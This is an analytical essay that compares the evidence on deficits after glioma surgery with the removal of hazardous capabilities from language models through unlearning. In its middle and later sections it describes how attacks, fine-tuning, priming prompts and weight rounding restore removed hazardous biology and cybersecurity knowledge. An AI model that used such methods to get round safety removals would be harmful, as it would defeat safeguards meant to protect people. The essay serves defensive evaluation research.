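Severe deficits affected 2% of patients before surgery, 33% in the first days after it, 9% at six months and 3% at a year. These figures understate the lasting damage, because at a year 18% of patients had new or worse minor or moderate deficits. The share with no deficit at all fell from 39% before surgery to 10% at a year, though Karnofsky scores had changed very little.

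The 18% and the 10% are hard to reconcile. If the share of patients without a deficit fell from 39% to 10%, at least 29% of patients developed one, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions or different numbers of patients. The study also had no comparison group, and the tumour or later treatment may have caused some of the losses. Brennum and colleagues still recommend awake mapping, which earlier studies associate with fewer severe deficits. They attribute their high figures to counting mild and cognitive problems and using patients' own reports. Sanai and colleagues' much lower figure of 1.6% at six months counts only language deficits.

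Surgeons don't agree on which deficits are minor. Vooijs, Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Level I and II deficits*, surveyed 395 neurosurgeons in 46 countries. Most classed losing gross movement or the ability to name things as major, but opinions varied widely on memory, emotional control and social relationships. Of those who answered the question, 96% said they would not accept even minor cognitive deficits to remove a whole tumour. The Danish results suggest that some surgeons may be causing such deficits without knowing it, because few hospitals look for them so thoroughly.

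### Temporary and lasting deficits

The number of deficits also depends heavily on when doctors count them. In the Danish study, patients had 11 times as many severe deficits in the first week as they did a year later.

Temporary deficits appear to have little effect on survival. Klingenschmid, Demetz and colleagues (2026), in *A Permanent but Not Transient Postoperative Deficit Has Impact on OS*, reviewed 496 people who had a first operation for glioma at one Austrian hospital. Patients whose deficits had gone by the follow-up visit, three to six months after surgery, lived about as long as those who never had one. Lasting deficits were associated with shorter survival in patients whose tumours lacked a mutation in the IDH gene, a group that includes glioblastoma. These patients lived 20 months on average with a lasting deficit and 32 months without. Those with a deficit that was new at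 the follow-up visit lived 14 months on average, compared with 29 months for those without one. The researchers found no such difference in patients with the mutation, who live much longer.

Surgery can't have caused all of these lasting deficits, because 32% of patients had a deficit just after the operation and 46% had one at follow-up. Klingenschmid and colleagues acknowledge that early regrowth of the tumour could explain new deficits at follow-up, and regrowth would also shorten survival. They call the association independent, but the statistical methods they list don't adjust for age or the amount of tumour removed.

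Other evidence also links new deficits to shorter survival, with similar weaknesses. *Neurosurgical Clinical Trials for Glioblastoma* describes a study of 306 patients in good general health before surgery. Median survival was 12.8 months for patients with no new deficit, 9.6 for those with a new language deficit and 9.0 for those with a new movement deficit. Each deficit group had fewer than 20 patients. *FLAIRectomy* cites a study of 115 patients in which a new deficit cancelled out the survival benefit of removing 95% of the tumour. In *Awake Glioma Surgery with Intraoperative Mapping*, by contrast, patients whose language got worse did not have significantly shorter survival, though that group was small.

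A surgeon may therefore reasonably accept a few weeks of weakness to remove more tumour. But a lasting deficit is a serious loss in itself, and in glioblastoma it may also take away some of the survival time the operation was meant to add.

### Thinking and working after surgery

Many people with gliomas have cognitive problems before surgery. In one of the 25 studies reviewed by Karagianni, Arvaniti and colleagues (2026) in *Neurocognitive outcomes following glioma diagnosis and treatment*, 79% of patients with high-grade gliomas had an impairment before their operation. Across the review, patients commonly got worse soon after surgery, then stabilised or improved. Without a test before surgery, a poor result afterwards is weak evidence that the operation caused the damage.

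Butterbrod, Synhaeve and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive impairment three months after surgery is an independent predictor of survival*, gave eight computerised tests to 114 people with glioblastoma three months after surgery. Although 71% had Karnofsky scores of 90 or 100, 87% were impaired on at least one test and 33% on at least half. The 87% figure exaggerates the problem. The researchers counted a score as impaired if it fell below roughly the 7th percentile of healthy people, so if the tests were independent, about 42% of healthy people would fail at least one, though hardly any would fail half.

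Impairment on two parts of the Stroop test, which measure processing speed and mental control, was associated with 23% and 26% shorter survival, even after adjustment for Karnofsky score. The tests therefore detected a difference between patients that the Karnofsky score had missed. Butterbrod and colleagues think this difference was probably a worse prognosis from the disease itself, not an early effect of treatment.

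Averages can also hide losses. *Dynamics in cognition and health-related quality of life* compares people with grade 2 and 3 gliomas before and after surgery. On one part of a timed task in which patients join circles in order, the median change was zero, but 17% of patients got worse by at least one standard deviation and 19% improved by at least that much. On learning a list of words, 31% got worse and 3% improved.

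Returning to work requires many abilities at once, so it can reveal losses that a short examination misses. Rydén, Carstam and colleagues (2020), in *Return to work following diagnosis of low-grade glioma*, used national registers to follow 381 patients in Sweden aged 18 to 60. A year before surgery, 88% were working, close to the 91% of similar people without a tumour. A year after surgery, 52% of all patients were working and 28% were working full time. After two years, 63% were working and 45% were working full time.

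Return to work is a broad measure but hard to interpret. Age, earlier sick leave, sickness benefits and chemotherapy all affect whether someone returns, and Rydén and colleagues counted people who had died as not working. The measure also gives little guidance so far on how much tissue to remove. According to *Association of extent of resection and functional outcomes in diffuse low-grade glioma*, 84% of patients returned to work within a year when surgeons removed all the visible tumour, and 69% when they removed tissue beyond it. The confidence intervals, 50 to 96% and 50 to 83%, overlap substantially.

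### Why a broad exam misses local loss

Most unlearning researchers check for collateral loss with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to physics. Like the Karnofsky scale, it condenses many abilities into one number. Suppose 2% of its questions are close to the unlearning target, and a model's score on those questions falls from 90% to 40%. If nothing else changes, the model's overall score falls by one percentage point, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

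Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, tested several methods for removing facts about particular people and other entities. With one method, NPO, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 72.1, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduces WMDP++, a benchmark designed to expose such losses. It adds harmless "boundary" questions to Li and colleagues' test of hazardous knowledge. The language model GPT-5.2 identified 25 topics in the hazardous biology questions and 25 in the cybersecurity ones, then wrote four harmless questions on each topic, imitating the technical depth and style of the originals. This produced 100 boundary questions per field.

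WMDP++ also includes three attacks that try to draw out the removed knowledge. One requires access to the weights because it uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that brings back the answers. The other two use only conversation. The tables give the highest score from any of the three attacks.

Two of the five unlearning methods in the comparison are new here. ELM trains a model to avoid words that an expert in the subject would use. OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning step so that it runs at right angles to the gradients on the retain set. These are the biology results, in which guessing would score about 25%:

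| Model and method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, best attack | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69% | – | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 66% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 54% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 42% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 62% | 38% |
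| Zephyr-7B, original | 66% | – | 59% | 72% | 98% |
| RMU | 32% | 36% | 58% | 69% | 47% |
| ELM | 27% | 54% | 53% | 46% | 28% |
| NPO | 25% | 52% | 42% | 37% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 41% | 47% | 60% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 31% | 47% | 53% | 58% | 36% |

The cybersecurity results follow the same layout, with MMLU's computing questions in place of biology:

| Model and method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, best attack | MMLU | School and college computing | Boundary questions |
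|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 44% | – | 60% | 56% | 97% |
| RMU | 27% | 27% | 23% | 26% | 25% |
| ELM | 30% | 33% | 54% | 52% | 38% |
| NPO | 36% | 42% | 49% | 43% | 77% |
| SimNPO | 28% | 39% | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| OrthoGrad | 28% | 40% | 41% | 29% | 57% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 42% | – | 59% | 57% | 96% |
| RMU | 30% | 32% | 58% | 52% | 46% |
| ELM | 29% | 35% | 53% | 48% | 35% |
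| NPO | 33% | 37% | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| SimNPO | 34% | 33% | 47% | 50% | 62% |
| OrthoGrad | 25% | 34% | 44% | 30% | 30% |

A broad exam can miss much of the damage from removing a capability. After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score fell from 58.7% to 57.6%, and even its score on the school and college biology questions fell by only three points. Its boundary score, however, fell from 98% to 47%.

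Direct questions about the hazard are misleading too. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO both reduced the hazardous biology score to about 25%, so a tester who looked only at that score would rate them equally. Under attack, the RMU model scored 28% and the SimNPO model 60%. But the RMU model had lost most of its boundary knowledge and a third of its MMLU score, so part of its resistance may come from general damage. The cybersecurity version of that model scored 23% on MMLU, no better than guessing. SimNPO damaged boundary knowledge almost as much but didn't make the hazardous knowledge hard to recover.

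None of the biology models combined an attack score near chance with a boundary score above 50%. SimNPO on Zephyr-7B kept the most boundary knowledge, but the model still answered 46% of hazardous questions when asked directly. The attacks scored slightly lower, at 41%, so a tester should count direct questions as one of the attacks.

### How far to trust the boundary scores

With only 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The largest drops far exceed that, but the difference between 26% and 29% could easily be chance.

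Only language models checked the biology questions, whereas a human expert checked the cybersecurity ones. The original models' near-perfect boundary scores are also suspicious, since they got about a quarter of school and college biology questions wrong. The supposedly expert questions may be easy, or their wording may give away the answers, a flaw that O'Brien and colleagues found in the hazardous test. If so, a drop in these scores might partly reflect trouble with technical language rather than lost knowledge.

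Diamant and colleagues used published models where they could. When they chose the settings themselves, they looked for the largest fall in hazardous knowledge with the least harm to MMLU scores. That procedure did not protect boundary knowledge, and a developer who tuned the settings to preserve it might lose less of it. Peleg and colleagues found that training on examples of nearby knowledge helped most of the methods they tried.

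A model can score low on questions about things it still knows. The Zephyr-7B model unlearned with ELM answered 28% of boundary biology questions correctly when they were asked on their own, but 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers, so most of the knowledge that seemed lost was still there. Much of the hazardous knowledge also remained, since beginning the prompt with ordinary biology questions raised the model's score on hazardous questions from 27% to 56%.

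With most of the other methods, the same kind of prompt lowered scores. For Zephyr-7B with SimNPO, the score on boundary questions fell from 67% to 25%. Someone who pasted related questions into a prompt would find the model much less useful than the 67% score suggests. *RA$^2$* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of damage and measures it by placing text on the hazardous subject before an unrelated, harmless exam question.

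### Loss at graded distances

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a much larger test with 352,961 questions. They took 584 topics from the hazardous biology questions and used software to rank Wikipedia articles by how similar they were to each topic. A language model then wrote questions from the articles. If $U(\theta, c)$ is a model's score on topic $c$, the average loss at distance $x$ from the target is

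$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \,:\, d(c) = x}\big[\,U(\theta_0, c) - U(\theta, c)\,\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta$ the unlearned one. A plot of $R(x)$ shows where the damage falls, which no single score can do.

For all eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B, the loss of ability was greatest near the target and shrank with distance, though with two of them, TAR and GradDiff, it stayed large at every distance. The curves of loss against distance were almost the same for three other models, which suggests that their shape depends more on the method than on the model.

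Models lost much less ability even on the nearest topics than on the hazardous questions, which seems to contradict WMDP++. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. Their questions covered the same subjects in a plainer style, while GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions to imitate the hazardous ones. If they are right, a vaccine researcher who writes in technical language would notice the damage more than a student with a simpler question on the same subject. Another possible explanation is that the Wikipedia facts are better known.

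Automatically calculated distances between articles are only a rough guide. For example, the articles ranked closest to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, include those on an album of that name and the colour orange.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) asked whether a developer could predict collateral loss before unlearning. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject groups and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, separately for each of the 100 sets.

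The study measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose on average by a factor of 5.20 on the passages to be forgotten, 3.80 on other passages from the same subject group and 2.42 on passages from different groups. In every combination of model and method, the damage shrank with distance from the passages to be forgotten but never disappeared. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, had far weaker effects, even on the passages to be forgotten.

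To compare methods of different strength, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)},$$

where PPL is perplexity, $f$ is the forget set and $e$ is the text whose damage the developer wants to measure. Because the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, $\rho$ compares the rise in loss on the two texts. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, 1 means equal harm to both, and anything above 1 means that the model lost more of what it should have kept. Using the Llama averages, the ratio for the same subject group is

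$$\rho = \frac{\log 3.80}{\log 5.20} = \frac{1.34}{1.65} \approx 0.81,$$

and for different groups it is about 0.54. Gradient ascent ran without a retain set in this experiment, so such poor selectivity isn't surprising.

Su and colleagues gave the same Llama models a multiple-choice test on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the target material, 3.6 on material in the same subject group and 2.9 on other groups. The loss on related material was therefore about 39% of the loss on the target, half of what perplexity implied. The models still answered 52% of questions on the target material correctly, compared with 61% before, so they had forgotten little of it.

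To predict $\rho$, the researchers described each pair of texts with 80 numerical features, such as length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the texts' average representations. They trained three kinds of statistical model on nine subject groups and tested them on the tenth. The best explained 58% to 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the language model and unlearning method. The most informative single feature was the distance between the two texts.

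These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best predictor was chosen after the test results were known. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three predictors explained 75%, 50% and 26%. The paper's rank correlations, which measure how well the predictions rank the pairs by damage, also conflict. The text gives 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models, but one table gives 0.59 for Llama under the same procedure. Su and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which forget sets to examine first, with full testing afterwards. They didn't try it on RMU.

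### Searching for holes

Damage can also affect abilities that nobody would think to test. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, took keywords from harmful text and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For example, text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. In the worst case, another model gave the lowest possible grade to the unlearned model's answers on 75.2% of these questions. The original model had been able to answer them.

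Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for harmless questions, on any subject, that the unlearned model would fail. Up to 98.7% of the unlearned model's answers to these questions received the lowest grade. This figure doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers rewarded the search model for finding failures and kept only its most successful questions. But it shows that the failures exist and that a fixed exam can miss them. When the researchers added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new failures appeared elsewhere.

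### A measurement protocol

These results support testing a model before and after removal, at several distances from the target, and reporting the scores for each distance separately. For a model meant to lose hazardous virology, the tests might be as follows.

| Distance from the target | Example | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Hazardous virology questions | Highest score from direct questions, rewordings and attacks, plus relearning cost |
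| Boundary | How a common virus enters cells, asked in technical language | Correct answers lost and gained |
| Same field | College biology and genetics | Correct answers lost and gained |
| Distant subjects | Law, history and arithmetic | Correct answers lost and gained |
| Specialist work | Designing a diagnostic test or analysing vaccine trial data | Success and time taken with each model |

The developer should choose the boundary questions in advance, have human specialists check them, and keep them out of the retain set, since a model trained on the test questions would look more capable than it is. The test also needs enough questions at each distance to detect a loss that matters. The margin of error is about ten percentage points with a hundred questions and about three with a thousand.

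In an average for each distance, gains on some questions can hide losses on others, as they did in the patients whose median cognitive score stayed the same. The developer should also report how many questions in each subject the model newly gets wrong and how many it newly gets right. Some questions should require written answers graded for correctness, because a measure that counts any reply as a success can't detect nonsense. Each question should appear both on its own and after related text, in plain and in technical language. The developer could also search for holes in the model's abilities, but should list the results separately because they don't estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

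The developer should then fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on harmless general text and run every test again. Abilities that return quickly were only suppressed, much as a patient's speech may return within weeks of an operation. This second round must include the hazardous questions, because fine-tuning may also restore the dangerous capabilities.

The specialist tasks correspond to asking whether a patient has gone back to work. Virologists in public health, vaccine developers and hospital laboratory staff would each do part of their normal work with the original model and the edited one, in random order and without knowing which was which. Recruiting them costs far more than running an exam, so a developer might test only the few versions that pass the other tests this way. The specialists would also have to agree with biosecurity experts on which tasks to include, because some legitimate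 virology work requires the knowledge the developer is trying to remove.

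## How far evidence from surgery carries over to AI models

The measurement protocol borrows its structure from the follow-up of patients. Whether developers can borrow more than that depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The target is entangled with useful function, so removing it causes damage.
2. Cutting further brings less and less extra benefit and does more and more damage.
3. Mapping can show which parts support useful function, so the cut can avoid them.
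4. What remains after the cut determines what returns.

If all four held for AI models, a developer should map the model's capabilities before removing any, stop near the point where the benefit levels off, and judge the result by which dangerous capabilities return and what else the model has lost.

### Premise 1: the target is entangled with useful function

The premise that dangerous and useful capabilities are tangled together has the best support. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword rules nor coarse edits to a model's representations can separate them. Useful abilities also depend on each other. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a network from random weights on only the material their specialised model was meant to keep, the network scored nearly 0% because it never acquired basic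 language. The most direct evidence comes from Wybitul and colleagues, who found that unlearning did less damage in their less tangled models.

Their experiment also suggests an objection to the comparison with surgery. They made models less entangled by training them differently, so entanglement is partly a developer's choice, whereas a surgeon has to accept the tumour's position. This is a good reason to plan for removal before training, but it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

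A more basic difference is that a tumour cell does nothing for the patient, whereas dangerous knowledge can also be useful. A surgeon who could pick out every cancer cell would face no trade-off. But a fact about how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker, so even if a network stored that fact in a place of its own, the AI developer would still have to decide whether to delete it.

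*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving such knowledge in the model. During further pretraining, the researchers put a special token before hazardous sentences so that the model associates hazardous answers with it. They report that refusals spread to related harmless questions much less than under ordinary refusal training. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so the method seems better suited to a model that people can use only through an interface than to one that anyone can download.

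### Premise 2: the benefit levels off while the damage grows

Evidence from surgery only partly supports this premise. The benefit of a wider margin levels off in breast cancer and melanoma, but *A review on surgical treatment options in gliomas* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites a retrospective study of glioblastoma in which survival kept improving in steps as removal increased from 95% to 100%.

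In models, the premise fits the results on filter width better than the results on unlearning strength. Proud and Fram used RMU on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove its ability to write Perl. The original model solved 94% of the test problems. The score declined slowly at first and was still 46% at step 367, but by step 373 it had fallen to 11%. With another method, RepNoise, the score dropped sharply in a single step in every run. A developer looking for the point where the benefit levels off could go from too little removal to too much between two tests.

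Proud and Fram tried to stop five new RMU runs at the right moment, but three of them damaged the model's ability in Bash, a neighbouring language, before reaching the target for Perl. They then added Bash examples to the retain set and ran five more, and all five damaged Bash before reaching the target.

Editing a single layer reduced performance gradually, and all five runs stopped with the target met and the measured damage within limits. But each of these models regained at least half of its lost performance after training on only eight examples. The gradual decline seems to have come with removal that was easy to reverse, although the single-layer and multi-layer edits also differed in other ways.

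Surgery can destroy an ability suddenly too, as when a cut severs a bundle of nerve fibres, but the surgeon gets a warning when the patient falters. A developer has to run tests every few steps to get that warning, and the tests must measure the ability itself. Proud and Fram found that how well the model predicted correct Perl programs was a poor guide to whether it could still write them.

### Premise 3: mapping can find useful function

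Surgeons who map the brain appear to remove more tumour and cause fewer deficits. Proud and Fram looked for a similar gain in AI models by testing four ways of locating a target before removing it, and none clearly beat untargeted editing. One method lowered a model's accuracy on facts about film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage the model's knowledge of other films. RMU, an untargeted method, lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, though the researchers didn't check for damage after so large a drop. Another method seemed to make removal more durable, but so did making the same edit to some randomly chosen features.

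These failures don't refute the premise. All four tests used models with at most about 2 billion parameters, and in *LACUNA*, where the researchers knew the right location, editing there did help.

Developers have much better instruments than surgeons, since software can record every activation in a model and disable any component for as long as necessary. The surgical procedure of disabling a part, testing the effect and then deciding whether to remove it therefore carries over to AI models. However, the expectation that useful function occupies a few compact, identifiable sites may not carry over.

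### Premise 4: what remains determines what returns

Glioma cells left behind after surgery multiply on their own. *Central nervous system regulation of diffuse glioma growth and invasion* (Picart and Hervey-Jumper, 2024) describes long, thin extensions that connect these cells to one another and help them repopulate the cavity.

A model's weights don't change on their own, so a removed capability returns only when someone does something to the model, though they may not intend to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model unlearned business questions and regained the answers after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. The paper's own results suggest that similar sentence structure matters more for this relearning than a similar topic.

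Rounding a model's weights can restore or remove abilities without any training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when people round the weights to 4 bits each to run the model on cheaper hardware. In contrast, Proud and Fram found that evaluating a retrained model at 16-bit precision removed 82% of the Perl ability that their gentlest attack had restored. Attacks with larger updates kept nearly all of their gains, so rounding is no defence, but testers should examine the exact version that people will run.

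An unlearned capability does seem to return more easily when the underlying knowledge remains in the weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that unlearning often uses inactive weights to suppress an answer, leaving the knowledge intact. Later training disturbs this suppression, and the answer returns. Their method restricts how much training can change weights that did not originally promote the hazardous output, which pushes it to change those that did. They then retrained unlearned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fifth of the forget set. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 36.7% to 42.3% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 30.9% to 31.5% in the one unlearned with their method.

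Yet what remains can't be the whole explanation. *DETER* describes models with about 1 billion parameters trained on web text from which medical documents had been filtered. One needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Another was trained on the same filtered data, but with a step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. It needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

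The second model had become slower to learn medicine, though it had been exposed to no less of it than the first. The compute needed to relearn a subject therefore depends on how readily a model learns it as well as on what the model still knows, and a model trained on filtered data doesn't set an upper limit. Some of the filtered model's quick recovery may also have come from adjusting to the style of research papers, since it had trained on web pages. Even the larger figure is only about 0.013 exaFLOPs, or a few cents of computing.

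This changes what "residual" can mean. After an operation, residual tumour is a quantity, such as 3 mL on a scan. For a model, it has to be a curve. Adapting the condition that Proud and Fram set for success, the residual hazard of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$H(B) = \max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f(a(\theta)),$$

where $A(B)$ is the set of attacks that cost at most $B$, $F$ is the set of question formats and $M_f$ is the score on the dangerous task in format $f$. With a budget of zero, $H$ is the elicitable hazard. With a large enough budget, removal makes no difference, because, as Proud and Fram note, the attacker could train a model from scratch.

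Time without a relapse is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a patient. Twenty years without a recurrence is good evidence that a patient is cured, but the same period of ordinary use would show very little about a model if nobody had tried to restore the ability. Evidence comparable to long follow-up would come from putting more effort and compute into trying to restore it.

### Staged operations and relearned concepts

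Surgeons can operate on slow-growing gliomas in stages, an approach that seems attractive for AI models. The surgeon removes tumour until mapping shows essential tissue, then stops. Over the following years, some functions move elsewhere in the brain. If the tumour grows back, the surgeon maps again and may be able to remove tissue that had to be left the first time. *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's* describes a patient whose language sites prevented complete removal. About three and a half years later, the surgeons found no language sites in that area and removed it.

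*Repeated Awake Surgical Resection(s) for Recurrent Diffuse Low-Grade Gliomas* (Duffau, 2022) reviewed 15 series with 630 patients who had repeat operations. The typical interval before the second operation ranged from about three to nearly seven years, and between 0% and 8.5% of patients had permanent deficits. In one series, patients survived 14.8 years with a second operation and 6.5 years without. Surgeons choose patients who are well enough for another operation, which probably explains some of the gap.

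The brain's ability to reorganise has limits. Picart and Hervey-Jumper cite a study in which 9 of 22 essential sites were no longer essential at a later operation, but the other 13 still were. *Can Non-invasive Brain Stimulation Be Considered to Facilitate Reoperation for Low-Grade Glioma* notes that only a subgroup of patients show such changes. According to Duffau, the fibre tracts below the surface adapt far less than the cortex. Patients also do not always recover fully. Satoer, Visch-Brink and colleagues (2015), in *Glioma surgery in eloquent areas*, found 11 studies that compared patients' thinking before surgery and at follow-up, and six still reported a decline.

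Some staged surgery doesn't rely on reorganisation. *Two-Stage Surgery in Patients with Diffuse Glioma* (Jeising, Reinken and colleagues, 2026) describes 36 patients who had two operations about 12 days apart, mostly because the tumour required more than one approach or the patient couldn't cooperate while awake.

Neural networks also reorganise. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and set the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score had risen to 0.915.

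After Lo and colleagues retrained the models, the concept had moved, often to neurons that had already represented something similar. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese". The recovery isn't surprising, because the models were retrained on the same task that had been damaged. The ranking of neurons by importance was also unreliable in another model, DistilGPT2, where removing random neurons did more harm than removing the supposedly important ones.

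A developer might still hope to copy the staged operation by removing part of a hazard, retraining the model so that useful abilities recover, and then removing more. Speech exercises help a patient recover without restoring the tumour, but retraining that repairs a model's knowledge of virology may also restore its knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. The developer would therefore need to test fully for the hazard after every round of retraining.

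The contrast isn't perfect, because tumours also benefit from the brain's adaptability. *Glioma synapses recruit mechanisms of adaptive plasticity* reports that neurons form connections with glioma cells, and that a protein involved in learning strengthens these connections. The stronger signals make the tumour grow faster. But a surgeon can still observe recovered speech and tumour regrowth separately, the first in the clinic and the second on a scan.

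### Who bears the harm

A patient with a glioma bears both the risk that the tumour returns sooner if the surgeon removes too little and the risk of losing speech or movement if the surgeon removes too much. The patient can therefore weigh one risk against the other and consent to the trade-off. Duffau points out that the patient's choice may change between operations. A 60-year-old who works full time may want to protect demanding mental skills that matter less to them after retirement.

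A patient can reasonably accept a higher risk of recurrence to keep the power of speech, because the patient will live with either outcome. Dangerous knowledge left in an AI model may harm people who have never used the model or heard of its developer, while removing too much harms users, including biologists and the defenders who prepare for attacks. A developer who accepts more residual hazard to keep a model useful is therefore accepting that risk on behalf of strangers, and neither the developer's preference nor the users' can substitute for the consent a patient gives.

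Giving different people different models would ease the conflict. Shilov and colleagues note that Selective Gradient Masking produces two versions of a model from one training run, a full version with the dual-use knowledge and another without it. Medical researchers and people working on biosecurity could use the full version, and everyone else could use the other. Someone would still have to decide whom to trust with the full version, and the arrangement would fail if anyone stole a copy of it.

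### Comparisons that no patient could undergo

AI researchers could have far better evidence than surgeons in one respect. They can copy a model, cut each copy differently and compare the results within days, whereas a surgeon can't operate on the same brain twice from the same starting point. Wybitul and colleagues ran the equivalent of at least 360 operations, trying four to six settings for every combination of model and method and repeating each setting five times.

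Researchers can test a thousand edits on copies of one model, but this is more like operating on one patient a thousand times than operating on a thousand patients, so the best setting for that model may be wrong for another. Most of these experiments also use small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities.

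The advantage also ends when the developer publishes the weights. A surgeon who leaves tumour behind can often operate again, but a developer cannot recall published weights, even if someone invents a better attack years later. The developer therefore has to do all the comparisons before release and allow for attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Which lessons transfer

Developers can already apply some lessons from surgery as methods. Others are only hypotheses to test on models, and several don't transfer.

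| Lesson from surgery | Status for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure recurrence and lost function in the same subjects | Method | Copies of a model make this easier than it is in patients |
| Compare different cuts on equally difficult cases | Method | Easy targets make deep removal look safer than it is |
| Disable a part and test before cutting, then keep testing | Method | Abilities can collapse within a few training steps |
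| Most of the benefit comes from the first part of the margin | Hypothesis | Results on filter width agree, but strong unlearning can produce cliffs |
| Mapping allows more removal with less damage | Hypothesis | The clearest gains so far come from knowledge planted in known weights |
| A narrow cut is enough if another treatment follows | Hypothesis | Monitoring might do the work of radiotherapy, but only behind an interface |
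| A long period without recurrence suggests a cure | Does not transfer | Capabilities return through someone's action, not with time |
| Wait for function to recover, then cut again | Does not transfer | Retraining can restore the hazard along with the useful ability |
| The patient's consent settles the trade-off | Does not transfer | Different people bear the two harms |
| Margins in millimetres, residual volumes and target percentages | Does not transfer | They depend on how particular tumours grow |

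The last row applies to every number in the surgical evidence. A developer has no reason to aim for 95% removal just because neurosurgeons once did, just as a melanoma surgeon has no reason to adopt the 1 mm margin used in breast cancer.

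## Choosing how much to remove

To choose how much to remove, a developer has to test the model itself, estimate the harm it could still cause after the removal, and judge what the lost abilities are worth. The developer can't take the amount from surgery. The estimate and the judgement are both uncertain, so it helps to know which options the developer can reject without them and how much the best choice depends on them.

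### Dominated options and the Pareto frontier

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. A developer who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose an option outside this set.

For example, in Diamant and colleagues' biology results for Zephyr-7B, the model's highest score on hazardous questions was 36% with RMU, and its score on boundary questions was 47%. With SimNPO, the figures were 46% and 67%. The other three methods left more hazardous knowledge than either of these and kept less boundary knowledge, so a developer could reject them without estimating any harm. Choosing between RMU and SimNPO is harder, because the model scored 20 points higher on boundary questions with SimNPO but also 10 points higher on hazardous ones. The better choice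 depends on how dangerous the hazardous knowledge is, which the test scores don't measure.

The frontier often gets steeper as removal becomes more thorough. Chen and colleagues derived its shape for a single small unlearning step. Suppose the gradients on the forget and retain sets meet at an angle $\varphi$ of at most 90 degrees, and measure each change in loss as a share of the largest that a step of that length could cause. If the developer insists on an amount of forgetting $Q$, their formula for the smallest possible rise in the retain loss becomes

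$$F(Q) = Q\cos\varphi - \sqrt{1-Q^2}\,\sin\varphi .$$

At 30 degrees, the developer can reach $Q = 0.5$ without any harm. The harm is 0.39 at $Q = 0.8$ and 0.87 at $Q = 1$, so the last 0.2 of forgetting does more harm than the 0.3 before it.

### A rule for picking one point

To choose a point on the frontier, the developer has to compare the two kinds of loss in the same units. Let $r(a)$ be the share of the hazard that remains at removal level $a$, and $c(a)$ the share of nearby useful ability that the model loses. $H$ is the expected harm if the developer removes nothing, which combines how likely misuse is with how bad it would be. $V$ is the value of the useful abilities at risk. The developer picks the level that minimises

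$$L(a) = H\,r(a) + V\,c(a).$$

One more step is worthwhile as long as it saves more than it costs:

$$H\,[r(a) - r(a+1)] > V\,[c(a+1) - c(a)].$$

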